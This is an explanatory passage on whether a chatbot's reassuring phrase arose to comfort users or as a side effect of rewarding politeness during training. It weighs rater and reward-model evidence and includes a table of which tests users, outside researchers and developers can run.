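The evidence counts against the purpose claim. Raters had no clear preference for the phrase, but they preferred polite sentences. The reward model gave the phrase about as many points as a polite sentence, and gave almost none to comfort expressed in different words, so it seems to have scored the phrase as politeness. When the researcher removed the reward for politeness, the phrase became almost as rare as before reinforcement learning. Most likely, the model learned the phrase from human text and sample replies, and the phrase then became common as a side effect of rewarding politeness. With 2,000 comparisons, though, the raters' true preference for the phrase could be as high as 53%, so comfort may have had a small influence.

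Different numbers would have supported the purpose claim. Suppose raters had chosen the phrase 58% of the time and shown no preference for the polite sentence. Suppose also that the reward model had given about 0.30 points to any comforting sentence but nothing to the phrase in a reply about parking. Reassurance would then be the best explanation of why training made the phrase common.

As for the intention claim, the developer wanted the chatbot to reassure people but had advised against reassuring them this way. The company running the chatbot wanted it to be warm and didn't specify any wording.

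The chatbot gave almost the same explanation with or without the system prompt, and whether or not it had written the phrase. Another model gave that explanation just as often. The chatbot was therefore right about some things, but its answer provided no evidence beyond what a reader could guess. A more accurate answer would have been that the user sounded worried, the chatbot had instructions to be warm, and training had rewarded polite wording.

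### Who can run which test

| Test | User | Outside researcher with open checkpoints | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried and calm messages | Yes, in small numbers | Yes | Yes |
| With and without the system prompt | Rarely | Yes, but a company's own prompt may be secret | Yes |
| Comparing checkpoints | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring fixed answers | No | If the reward model is public | Yes |
| Studying the raters' choices | No | If the preference data is public | Yes |
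| Retraining | No | If the training data is public and computing power allows | Yes |
| Testing the phrase on readers | Informally | Yes | Yes |
| Several wordings of the question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inserting a phrase the model didn't write | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Having another model explain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking what the developer wanted | Published documents | Published documents | Internal documents too |

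A user should start a new conversation for each attempt and switch off any memory feature, so that earlier chats don't influence later ones. One person can run twenty worried and twenty calm conversations in an evening. With so few, the user would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if worry raised the rate from 20% to a little over 60%. The leading questions need fewer attempts, because if a chatbot agrees with several incompatible explanations, its agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

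An outside researcher can learn a lot about an open model, but the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot with different training. A developer can run every test on its own chatbot, but it has a commercial interest in the answer, since "to reassure you" sounds better than a side effect. Outsiders would need to see the prompts, the scores and the number of training runs before relying on the developer's conclusions.
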